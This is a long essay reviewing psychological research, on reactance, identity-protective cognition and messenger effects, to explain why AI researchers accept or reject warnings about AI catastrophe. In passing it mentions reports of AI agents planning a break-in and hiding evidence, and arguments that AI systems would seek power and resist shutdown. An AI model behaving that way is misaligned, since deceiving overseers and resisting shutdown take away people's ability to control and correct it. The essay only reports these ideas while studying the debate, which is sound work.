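Forceful messages in these experiments use phrases such as "you must", "it is impossible to deny" and "stop the denial". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that forceful wording, compared with milder wording, had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. The correlation with anger means that someone who reads the forceful version will be angrier than someone who reads the mild one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

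Forceful wording appears to affect persuasion much less than it affects anger. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If forceful wording worked only by making people angry, its effect on persuasion would be roughly 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05. A reader of the mild version would then be more persuaded than a reader of the forceful version only about 53% of the time. This calculation leaves out negative thoughts, which overlap with anger. It also assumes that anger reduces persuasion, when some people are probably angry because they already disagreed. Even so, it suggests that forceful wording reduces persuasion less than its critics tend to suppose.

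Other reviews find an effect in the same direction but are cautious about its size. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. Results varied a lot between studies, and the kind of sample and the participants' age and gender made a difference. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that, in the same review, the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. It also reports a hint that reactance reduces persuasion more among men. If the finding about men holds up, it matters for AI research, a field with many men.

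The 2025 meta-analysis found almost no difference in reactance (a correlation of −0.02) between messages about what people stand to gain and messages about what they stand to lose. Warnings of catastrophe are about loss, and on this evidence that alone does not make people feel pressured.

Insulting an audience is more likely to backfire. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which one anti-drug advertisement for adolescents read "Only complete idiots would do drugs", and another read "It's your health, your body, your brain". Adolescents who saw the milder one reported less intention to use cannabis. A speaker who says that no reasonable person could doubt the danger of AI is also insulting doubters, though more politely.

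A listener's reaction also depends on how they felt beforehand. In an experiment by Rosenberg and Siegel, controlling messages provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain, but no more than supportive messages did in people who had felt uncertain. Rosenberg and Siegel have also proposed a "reactive spiral", in which one threat makes people more sensitive to the next. This could happen on social media, where a researcher who has just read ten posts calling the whole field reckless may take a mild proposal about testing as another attack.

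### What lowers it

The simplest remedy is to remind people that they are free to refuse. The best-known version adds "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request, such as asking a stranger for bus fare. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found that the phrase increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

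They then assessed the quality of the experiments and found that only seven had a low risk of bias. In those seven, the effect was 0.11, and zero was well within the margin of error. By one of their estimates, only 6% of such experiments should produce a statistically significant result, compared with 5% if the phrase had no effect. Without better experiments, there is little reason to expect much from the phrase.

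Reminders at the end of longer messages have a mixed record too. Reynolds-Tylus describes one experiment in which students who read a message about exercise felt less threatened when it ended by telling them that the choice was theirs. In another, on recycling, the reminder helped only when the rest of the message was forceful. In a third, on radio advertisements for organ donation, the reminder didn't help, though it was fewer than ten words long. Rosenberg and colleagues add that a reminder can be counterproductive after a mild message. Perhaps it makes people wonder why the speaker mentioned their freedom.

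Offering more than one way to comply has worked in the few experiments on it. Students felt less threatened by advice to wear sunscreen or protective clothing than by advice to wear only one of them. Giving a reason may also help. *Don't touch that dial*, one of the few experiments that concern technology, tested messages about changes to smart thermostats. People who received a transparent justification had fewer negative thoughts and slightly less anger (1.49 against 1.77 on the scale used).

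The table below applies these findings to two versions of one warning about AI. Both describe the same danger and are meant to win support for the same policy.

| Part of the message | Controlling version | Non-controlling version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | "It is impossible to deny that AI could escape human control." | "There is evidence that AI could escape human control." | An absolute claim becomes a claim about evidence |
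| People who disagree | "No reasonable person still doubts this." | "Experts disagree about how likely this is." | The insult is gone |
| The request | "You must support licenses for training the most powerful models." | "Please consider supporting licenses for training the most powerful models, or tests by outside experts." | A command becomes a suggestion with two options |
| The ending | "There is no alternative." | "What you support is up to you." | The reader gets the choice back |

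The left-hand version is also less accurate. Many reasonable people doubt that AI could escape human control, so a scientist who objects to "impossible to deny" may be reacting to a false statement rather than to a loss of freedom. Most experiments on forceful language have this problem, because the forceful version nearly always claims more than the mild one. Scientists probably notice overclaiming more than most people do, since they regularly check one another's papers for it.

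The last row has a different problem. Health campaigners can honestly tell people that flossing is their choice, because nobody plans to make it compulsory. Someone arguing for a licensing law can tell readers that supporting it is their choice, but the law would bind them either way. A researcher might well find "it's up to you" a little insulting.

### What a call for a pause threatens

Researchers value being able to choose their own questions, and universities protect that choice as academic freedom. A call to pause, license or stop research openly threatens it. A pause removes the freedom entirely while it lasts, whereas a licensing requirement only makes it harder to use. The theory therefore predicts more anger about a pause, if researchers expect both to apply to their own work.

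By contrast, a bare claim that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction contains no request for action. Listeners may think the figure absurd, but they are free to accept, dispute or ignore it, so the theory predicts disagreement and little reactance.

Fransen and colleagues list three freedoms that persuasion can threaten: to hold an attitude or act on it, to change it, and to avoid committing to any position. A researcher whose colleagues keep asking for their p(doom) may resent the question because it threatens the freedom not to have an opinion. Listeners can also take a probability as the start of an argument for restrictions. In Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, students barely changed their views after an order they knew would be the only one, but changed them a lot when they expected four more. Similarly, an engineer who hears a 5% risk estimate as the first of several demands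 could react to the rest before anyone has made them.

Surveys about climate change show that people can respond differently to a problem than to the limits it might justify. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes findings from Switzerland, where 81% of people said they would pay more for local and seasonal products but only 40% were willing to give up their car. AI researchers show some of the same pattern. In the AI Impacts survey, they broadly agreed that research on AI's risks deserves a higher priority, which would require no sacrifice from most of them. But several of the most prominent researchers objected loudly when the pause letter asked companies to stop training larger models.

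Yann LeCun's joke that the Church of 1440 had called for a moratorium on the printing press fits the theory well, because it defends a freedom and belittles the people who threaten it by casting the letter's signatories as censors. But LeCun and Andrew Ng also gave ordinary policy reasons in their broadcast, such as the benefits that a pause would delay. We can't tell from the joke alone whether LeCun opposed the pause because it felt like an attack or mocked it because he already thought it was a bad idea.

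### Does the theory fit AI researchers?

No published study appears to have measured reactance in AI researchers, or in scientists responding to limits on their own research. Applying it to the AI dispute therefore means extrapolating from studies of other people and other subjects. Many of those experiments used students and advice about drinking, drugs or sunscreen. Since the kind of sample changes the results, a forceful message may not affect machine-learning researchers the way it affects students.

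Researchers probably care more about their work than students do about flossing, and reactance grows with the importance of the threatened freedom, so researchers may feel it more strongly. But they also argue for a living, so they may produce many counter-arguments without feeling angry or threatened.

Several episodes in the dispute are hard to explain as reactance. Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, when hardly anyone was proposing to restrict AI research. The angriest replies to the pause letter came from AI ethics researchers, who wanted stricter rules for companies. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, eight weeks of reading and polite discussion left the median skeptic's estimate almost unchanged. If pressure had been the main reason those skeptics resisted the arguments, they should have moved further in a setting with very little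 pressure.

More recent evidence also fits the theory poorly. More than half of the researchers in the November 2026 survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Most AI researchers don't work on frontier models, so a slowdown would mainly limit other people's freedom. Psychologists have measured reactance to threats against somebody else's freedom, but here it was evidently too weak to prevent a majority. The 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a better test, because their own work is at stake, and they asked for tools to pace it. The statement did not order anyone to stop, and people choose whether to sign, so the theory would not predict much resentment, but it also doesn't explain why they wanted the tools.

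The simplest alternative explanation is that many researchers think a pause is bad policy. They may expect careless companies or other countries to catch up, or doubt that anyone could check whether a lab had stopped. Some fear that licenses would protect large companies from small ones. People can hold these views without feeling pressured, even if they think there is a 10% chance of extinction. A researcher who thinks the danger is real and that a pause would make it worse has good reason to object strongly.

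The standard measure of reactance doesn't distinguish these objections from defensiveness. If a researcher reads a call for a pause and writes, "This would hand the lead to whichever lab cares least about safety," a coder would count that as a negative thought, whether or not it is a good objection. Negative thoughts make up half of the reactance score. This is another reason to measure felt threat first, and to compare people who read differently worded versions of the same proposal.

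An experiment could separate the explanations fairly well. Researchers would read one of the two versions in the table, or a bare statement of probability, and rate how threatened and angry they felt. They would then separately estimate the risk and give their opinion of licenses. If opposition to licenses depended on the wording, and researchers who felt threatened opposed them more, reactance would be part of the explanation. If the same share opposed licenses after either version, their objection would be mostly to the policy. Even a polite request can threaten a freedom, so another group could read about an equally strict license for work they don't do, such as building data centers.

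Such a study would need about 90 researchers per version to detect an effect on anger as large as the one in the 2025 meta-analysis, and about 1,700 per version to detect the much smaller effect on persuasion. Comparing just two versions would therefore take about 180 researchers for anger, more than the 111 that Field's survey reached. For persuasion it would take about 3,400, which is more than answered the AI Impacts survey but fewer than answered UCL's.

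## Do researchers reject the arguments to protect their group identity?

Researchers can resist a warning even if accepting it would require nothing of them, because agreeing would set them apart from people whose respect they need. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than accuracy. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning done to keep one's standing in a valued group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea with colleagues to explain why Americans disagree so bitterly about guns, nuclear power and climate change. Some people who worry about AI now explain others' skepticism in much the same way.

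### When it pays to agree with the group

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, set out to explain why white men in the United States worry less than women and minorities about many dangers, from handguns to red meat. Lack of education can't be the reason, since the gap between men and women appears even among scientists who specialize in assessing risk.

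In a study of 1,800 people, Kahan and colleagues found that gender and race affected how much people worried about risks only in combination with their values. The least worried were white men who favored hierarchy and individualism. Kahan and colleagues interpret this as defensiveness, arguing that people become extremely skeptical of a danger when critics blame it on an activity central to their role in society. They argue that women, minorities and egalitarian white men react the same way when critics target activities central to their roles. AI researchers who hear that their work could end humanity are in a similar position.

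Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* why rejecting arguments to protect a group identity can make sense for an individual. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may find that his coworkers shun him. An English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax can expect much the same. Neither can change the climate by having the right opinion, so being wrong does them almost no harm, while disagreeing with their friends could do them a lot. But if everybody behaves like this, a society can't agree on facts it needs to protect itself.

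The group identity explanation works only if a belief has become a sign of membership and one person's belief hardly affects the outcome. Kahan and colleagues think few facts ever become signs of membership. Americans don't divide into camps, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

The other condition is less certain to hold for AI than for climate change. Suppose a researcher's opinion has one chance in a billion of deciding whether humanity survives. That barely affects the researcher's own safety, but across eight billion people it amounts to eight lives on average, which should matter to anyone who cares about strangers. The heads of AI companies and the people who design their safety tests have far more influence.

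### Does knowledge make the division worse?

In the 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues tested another explanation, that people disagree about risks because they don't understand the science. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and gave them science questions and mathematical word problems. If this explanation were right, people who scored higher should have worried more. They worried very slightly less, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, the ability and inclination to work with numbers.

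Values made a much bigger difference. People who favored hierarchy and individualism rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while people who favored equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. Concern rose slightly with scientific and mathematical skill among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but fell among the individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the most skilled people. The same was true for nuclear power.

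This result became famous, but the correlation between ability and concern was small. At −0.12, it accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in concern. A single survey also can't show that ability made anyone more skeptical, and Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments.

They ran one themselves. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. One version was about a cream for skin rashes:

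| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the percentages. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. The tempting answer is "better", because 223 is much larger than both 75 and 107.

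Both comparisons are misleading. Comparing 223 with 75 leaves out the people who didn't use the cream, and rashes often clear up by themselves. Comparing 223 with 107 ignores that 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not, so more users than non-users would recover even if the cream were useless. If the users had recovered at the same rate as the non-users, about 249 of them would have got better instead of 223, so the cream did harm.

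Even among participants in the top half for numeracy, only 48% got the skin-cream versions right, compared with 75% in the top tenth.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a study of cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. When the columns read "crime fell" and "crime rose", the tempting answer is that bans reduce crime, and the correct answer is that they increase it. A liberal who supports gun control likes the tempting answer and has no reason to look further. A conservative dislikes it, checks again, and finds the mistake if they are good with numbers. When Kahan and colleagues swapped the column labels, liberals had a reason to check instead.

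People were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, to defend what their side believes. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the extra bias among numerate people could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

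### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Some early failures to reproduce this result were easy to dismiss. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) fairly objects that one replication attempt used only 66 students, but later attempts were much larger.

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) registered their analysis before running the study, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. With about 3,000 participants, they did not find that numerate people were generally more biased. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count that replication as a mixed result rather than an outright failure.

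Their own test is the most convincing, because they first confirmed with one of the original researchers that their sample of 2,355 Americans was representative enough. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. More numerate people did better, and by the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the pattern was the opposite of the one he found, though the difference could have been due to chance. People with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the result suited their politics, compared with 2 points for people with above-average numeracy.

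Stagnaro and colleagues did find bias. Across the five topics, people were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when it favored their own side.

Other results are mixed. An Australian team reproduced the original finding with climate change. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues tested 1,114 people on topics such as masks and lockdowns and found no political bias. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports that people judged evidence to suit their attitudes, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed that. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that people who reason well tend to hold more pro-science beliefs on many controversial subjects.

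The better evidence suggests that people who are good with numbers are more likely to read data correctly, even on a subject that makes them angry. Kahan's experiment is popularly taken to show that intelligent people are better at fooling themselves, but that claim has weak support, so it is a weak basis for explaining why some AI researchers dismiss the danger.

A modest bias remains, and it could affect AI researchers too. But it is hard to see how a nine-point bias could produce disagreements as large as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, where the two sides' final estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Small biases may add up over years of reading, but nobody has measured whether they do.

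### The prior-beliefs explanation

Liberals and conservatives belong to different groups, but they also have different beliefs about gun control before they see any data. Someone who already has reasons to think that bans reduce crime will be surprised by a study that suggests otherwise and will look harder for a mistake, as people do with a surprising restaurant bill. This extra scrutiny can produce the same pattern of answers without any loyalty to a party.

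Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tried to separate political bias from bias toward prior opinions by asking 1,000 Americans beforehand what they expected a gun ban or a new skin cream to do. Numerate people were more biased toward their own prior opinions, even about skin cream, on which no party has a position, but they were not more biased toward their political side. Yu and Opfer suspect that numerate people are overconfident.

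Participants in their study were right 49.9% of the time on the first problem, about what they would have achieved by tossing a coin, so some may not have been trying. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs, and accounting for them reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Both explanations are probably partly true, to degrees that vary with the subject and the sample.

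People's prior beliefs about AI differ sharply, and those beliefs affect how they judge new evidence. Suppose a researcher has trained language models for ten years and has never seen one pursue a goal of its own. If this researcher reads that AI agents planned a break-in and hid the evidence, they will first suspect a leaky sandbox or careless instructions. This suspicion might be an attempt to defend the profession, but it is also what ten years of experience would suggest. A colleague who has long expected AI to deceive people will probably accept the same report after a quick read. Both are judging the report by what they already believe, and an observer who calls only one of them biased is making the same mistake.

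If researchers reject the arguments because of their prior beliefs, they should change their minds as contrary evidence accumulates, whereas a belief that protects their place in a group may last as long as the group holds it. How their opinions change over several years is therefore better evidence of which explanation is right than their first reaction to a single incident.

### Can professional judgment resist the bias?

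Kahan's experiments on politics tested ordinary members of the public, but experts might do better inside their own subject. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this by comparing 253 sitting judges with 800 members of the public, 217 lawyers and 284 law students. On contested questions such as climate change, the judges divided along cultural lines like everybody else.

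Participants then interpreted statutes in made-up cases. In one, they had to decide whether an officer broke a disclosure law by alerting a counseling center. The center supported abortion rights in some participants' version of the case and opposed abortion in others'. The law and the officer's conduct were the same in both versions.

Kahan reports that when the center was pro-choice, 52% of one group of the public and 53% of a culturally opposed group found a violation. When the center was anti-abortion, the groups' answers differed more, and 60% of the more egalitarian group found a violation. The judges' and lawyers' answers to the legal problems did not vary with their cultural values.

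Law students, however, were only a little less biased than the general public. They already knew a good deal of legal vocabulary, so it was probably practice that protected the judges and lawyers. Kahan and colleagues call this trained ability to see which features of a case matter "situation sense", a phrase from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn.

The question for AI is which parts of the argument about catastrophe a machine-learning researcher has practiced on. Such a researcher finds out within days or weeks whether a training run worked, and other people soon check any claim about why. Some questions in the dispute resemble this work:

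- whether a model in an experiment could tell that it was breaking an instruction
- whether a training method that works on small models will work on larger ones
- whether better sandboxes would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face

Researchers have had no practice with some other questions, such as whether governments could contain an AI that was causing a trillion dollars of damage, because no such case has occurred. The last premises of Carlsmith's argument are of this kind, and the superforecasters doubted them most.

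Forecasts about the technology itself fall between these extremes. Experts' knowledge helped them beat the superforecasters at predicting AI progress, but researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts survey shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded. That sensitivity to wording is a reason to doubt that researchers have situation sense when they forecast AI.

People who study AI risk full time have the same problem. They have read far more than others about how humanity might lose control of AI, just as the law students had read more about law, but they have had no more feedback than anyone else on whether their predictions of catastrophe are right.

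The study of judges has a more basic limit when applied to AI researchers. Kahan and colleagues tested whether professional training could overcome political loyalties from outside the courtroom. When an AI researcher hears that the field is dangerous, the group under attack is the profession itself. A study that asked judges whether courts do more harm than good would be a closer comparison, and it might have had a different result.

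### When a warning condemns a life's work

Researchers who are told that their field has risks, as medicine does, can respond by being more careful and still think well of themselves. But the claim that the field will probably kill everyone implies that a person who has spent twenty years building it has done something terrible, even if the speaker never says so. Most AI researchers chose their work partly because they thought it would help people, so this accusation is harder to accept than being told they are wrong about a fact.

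*Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* directly asks lab employees to leave their jobs. In its discussion, one person suggested that they unionize and strike for a pause. Strikers could still be proud to be AI researchers.

Other proposals treat the researchers as the enemy. In another online discussion, someone hoped that publicizing the views of "pro-AI, anti-human extremists" would produce a "moral backlash" against AI. A few people in the field do say they would welcome digital successors to humanity. But someone pointed out in reply that most AI researchers do things like inventing programming languages for statistics or proving theorems about idealized decision problems, and that their work merely appears at the same conferences. A campaign to make "AI researcher" a shameful job title would stigmatize all of them.

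People who want more stigma around work on the most powerful models argue that fewer talented people would do it if it were embarrassing. Identity-protective cognition suggests that this would work better on students who have not yet joined the field than on people already in it, because insiders would have more reason to look for faults in the argument and to trust only one another. This is an extrapolation, since nobody seems to have tested how moral criticism affects AI researchers' beliefs.

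The response to Coxon's resignation is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him instead of defending the group. But many of them already shared his fears, so they had little to defend. Some people who worry about AI recommend criticizing particular acts, such as a company's broken promises, rather than people's jobs. This seems sensible, because an engineer can accept that a company broke a promise without thinking that engineering is shameful.

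Labels have an effect similar to stigma. Once people use "doomer" as an insult, colleagues may group a researcher who puts the risk at 10% with those who expect everyone to die. The easiest way to avoid this is to say nothing, or to joke about the doomers before anyone asks. Goertzel's remark about hiring Coxon shows that the label can hurt the person it is applied to. "Accelerationist" has the same effect on someone who merely thinks a pause is bad policy.

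Still, most of the field has not split into camps. If opinions on AI risk had become signs of group identity throughout the profession, the mixed views that Field and Bao found would be rarer. The identity explanation fits the people who argue in public better than it fits the thousands who only answer surveys.

Researchers may also have no settled view to protect. A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have a considered probability of catastrophe. On this view, they are cautious about claims that lack precedent and set the whole hypothesis aside. The probabilities they give in surveys, and their apparent rejection of the arguments, would then mean very little.

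### Identity, career and money

People often say researchers are "biased because it's their job", which mixes up several explanations. Each explanation in the table below predicts something different about what a skeptical researcher privately thinks and what might change their mind.

| Source of the skepticism | Private view | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Group identity | The danger is small | A change of mind among respected colleagues |
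| Career | The danger may be serious, but saying so is costly | Anonymity or a secure job |
| Money | Either, since people can hide a fear or talk themselves out of it | Selling the shares or leaving the company |
| Prior beliefs | The danger is small | Enough contrary evidence |

Coxon's claim that senior people sound measured in public and frightened in private is about career and public relations. If he is right, these pressures bias what those people say, not what they believe. Clune's recollection that admitting worry could hurt a career also describes a pressure on speech.

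Before 2012, Krueger knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. Trusting colleagues who seem to know more is usually a good policy for a newcomer. After ten years in the field, he decided that their main reasons were "cultural and historical". If each researcher assumes that someone else has checked the argument, a whole profession can stay skeptical without anyone protecting a group identity.

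The surveys and interviews gave mixed evidence on whether money explains the skepticism. Academics had less money at stake than company researchers but were not clearly less skeptical. Self-interest may explain what some executives say, but it is a poor explanation of skepticism in universities.

Money can also keep people in a job they believe is dangerous. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone but that their own choices won't make a difference. Such a person might decide to get rich in the meantime, though the page adds that real motives are seldom so simple. Kahan's refinery worker also reasons that one person can't affect the outcome, but he adjusts his belief to suit his friends, whereas the engineer keeps the belief and takes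 the salary.

Researchers who worry about extinction may stay in their jobs for reasons other than greed or denial. *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don’t AI Researchers Quit?* was written for outsiders who had begun to suspect that these researchers were lying. Some researchers think their own project is harmless. Others think the benefits of advanced AI outweigh even a risk of extinction, or that AI will reduce other threats to humanity by more than it adds. Someone with any of these beliefs can put the risk at 10% and keep working with a clear conscience. So we can't infer from someone's job that they secretly disbelieve in the danger or have talked themselves out of it.

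### Communities where alarm is normal

An organization devoted to preventing catastrophe can put pressure on its members, just as a skeptical university department can. If a researcher at a safety institute announces that their p(doom) has fallen to 0.1%, colleagues may respond with polite interest, but they and whoever pays the researcher's salary may also wonder why this person works there. The researcher is in a similar position to the refinery worker in Oklahoma City.

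Andrew Ng, whose joke about overpopulation on Mars helped make worry about AI unfashionable, offers a psychological explanation for the worried side's views in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He says he has seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks some of them then keep going because they want to be consistent with their earlier statements. He also points to material incentives, such as regulations that would burden a company's competitors.

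Ng gives no figures, and his account applies equally to a famous skeptic whose jokes were well received in 2015. He says he usually argues about what a policy would do because any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He openly states his own loyalty to the AI community and to open-source software.

The summit attendees and the safety researchers in Field's sample were far more worried than other respondents. This fits the idea that worried communities reinforce their members' beliefs, but people who are already worried are also more likely to join such communities, and people who find the subject silly probably work on something else.

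These communities also tolerate a lot of disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% can attend the same conference, and Garfinkel could criticize the classic arguments in public. Membership may depend more on agreeing that the problem matters than on accepting any particular probability.

The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration were also no more stubborn than the skeptics. Over eight weeks, their median estimate of the odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, while the skeptics' rose by a fifth.

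The idea of identity-protective cognition does have one practical use. It gives people who can't judge the technical arguments a reason to put extra weight on conclusions that hurt a person's standing in their own group. Bengio spent decades building neural networks, so his change of mind is more informative than the alarm of someone who entered the field to prevent a catastrophe. Coxon is a weaker case, because many of his colleagues agreed with him and he may have been worried before he arrived. A well-known safety researcher who publicly cut their p(doom) to 1% would deserve the same extra weight as Bengio.

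## Does it matter who delivers the warning?

Some people who ignore a campaigner's warning about AI take the same warning seriously when it comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. This is an example of the messenger effect, in which people's response to a message depends on who delivers it. Listeners who can't check every step of an argument have good reason to consider the speaker's knowledge and interests. Deciding how much to discount a warning from each kind of speaker is harder.

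### Expertise, honesty and interest

Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise, which is whether speakers are in a position to know, and trustworthiness, which is whether they honestly report what they know. In a classic experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles on four questions, such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine in the near future. Some copies named a source that students trusted, like the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others a source they distrusted, like the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students learned the facts equally well either way. But the net share who moved toward the article's position was about 23% with a trusted source and 7% with a distrusted one.

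Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Readers of the trusted sources had drifted back, while readers of the distrusted ones had moved toward the article's view, apparently because they remembered the argument but no longer connected it with the source. Later research found this "sleeper effect" only under fairly narrow conditions, such as when people learn the source after reading the message. The effect probably helps AI warnings very little, since critics keep reminding readers of the source.

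Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) studied how listeners explain a speaker's position. Listeners may suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's background has produced a one-sided view of the facts, or a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker is telling the audience what it wants to hear. Students in their experiment read a speech in favor of protecting the environment. Those who had reason to expect the opposite position, because the speaker had a business background or was addressing business people, judged the speaker less biased and found the speech more persuasive. A statement against the speaker's interest persuades because neither bias would explain it.

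It is reasonable for listeners to weigh a warning by who delivers it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger of escaping human control. An executive who profits from looking powerful might be equally likely to issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, so hearing it should leave the listener at 10%. A professor who has spent a career in the field might be five times as likely to issue the warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Hearing it from the professor then raises the listener's odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%.

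The executive's self-interest gives the listener no reason to go below 10% either, though people often do when they dislike the person speaking.

### Speakers who share the listener's values

Listeners also give more credit to people who seem like them. In 2010 Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this on about 1,500 American adults, using a proposal to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Some participants read unattributed arguments for and against the vaccine. Others read the same arguments attributed to fictional experts, whose photographs and book titles hinted at their cultural values.

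When each expert took the side that people with the expert's values would normally take, participants with different values disagreed more than they did with no speakers at all. When the experts swapped sides, participants disagreed much less. An engineer who loves technology might therefore take a warning about AI more seriously from another enthusiast than from somebody who has always disliked Silicon Valley.

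Real speakers are harder to control than invented ones because the audience can stop seeing them as part of its group. When a machine-learning professor starts warning about extinction, some former admirers soon see the professor as a "doomer" who no longer shares the values that made the warning persuasive.

A 2021 field test of climate advertising by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues is closer to real conditions. For a month, they showed online videos to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a former Republican congressman, a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. In a sample of 1,600 people, the campaign raised Republicans' acceptance that climate change is happening, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points. But the comparison group saw no videos, so the result doesn't show whether a Democrat reading the same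 script would have done worse.

Few experiments vary who delivers a claim about AI. In one online experiment on AI's environmental impact, positive and negative messages changed people's views on regulation and subsidies, but it hardly mattered whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist. Neither has an obvious stake in the matter, so comparing a company executive with a professor might give a different result. The closest evidence from a technical audience is Field's survey, in which respondents rated a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell more favorably than the other reading material. The passages also differed in content, so Russell's name may not be the reason for the higher rating.

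Some people who work on AI risk worry that the public mostly hears about it from nerdy white men and concludes that it doesn't concern people like themselves. Polling gives this worry little support. Women are more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to favor regulation or a pause, even though the typical messenger is a man.

### Announcing that experts agree

Climate campaigners have often cited the figure that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Many people underestimate this agreement, so learning the figure might change their minds. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments and found that such messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the facts by only 0.12. A 2024 study with 10,527 people in 27 countries found a similar pattern for climate change, and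 the message did not increase support for public action.

The effect on belief is small even when scientists almost all agree. With AI, the first difficulty is finding a consensus to announce. The 97% refers to an observed process with a known cause, while human extinction from AI is a forecast, and half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey put its probability below 5%. A campaigner who announced that half of AI researchers give it at least a 5% chance would be describing a disagreement, and listeners could reasonably find the figure alarming or reassuring.

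Even specialists in AI risk don't agree on what to fear most. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5%. Concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and AI with dangerous capabilities were all within about five percentage points of weapons and cyberattacks. The experts' top concerns also didn't always match their own ratings of harm. For example, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth for severity.

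The one-sentence statement of May 2023 got around the problem by listing names. A list shows that serious people hold a view, which was useful when many listeners assumed that none did, but it doesn't show what share of the field agrees. Climate skeptics used the same method in the Oregon petition, which carried more than 31,000 signatures from people with science degrees. Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that the petition canceled out the effect of the 97% message when people saw both. LeCun would quickly dispute any announcement of agreement about AI, and he is much better qualified than most of the people who signed that petition.

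Most researchers do accept more modest statements, for example that research on reducing AI's risks deserves a higher priority. Announcing one of those would be honest and might surprise people who think the whole field finds the subject silly, but it would do little to help anyone who wants a pause.

### Whom people trust on AI

Many Americans believe the warnings without trusting the executives who give some of the best-known ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have held both views. Only 3% trusted those leaders a lot.

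General distrust is different from thinking the warnings are a sales pitch. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll from the same month in which about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. That suspicion dominates online argument, but Landymore calls the skeptics a loud minority.

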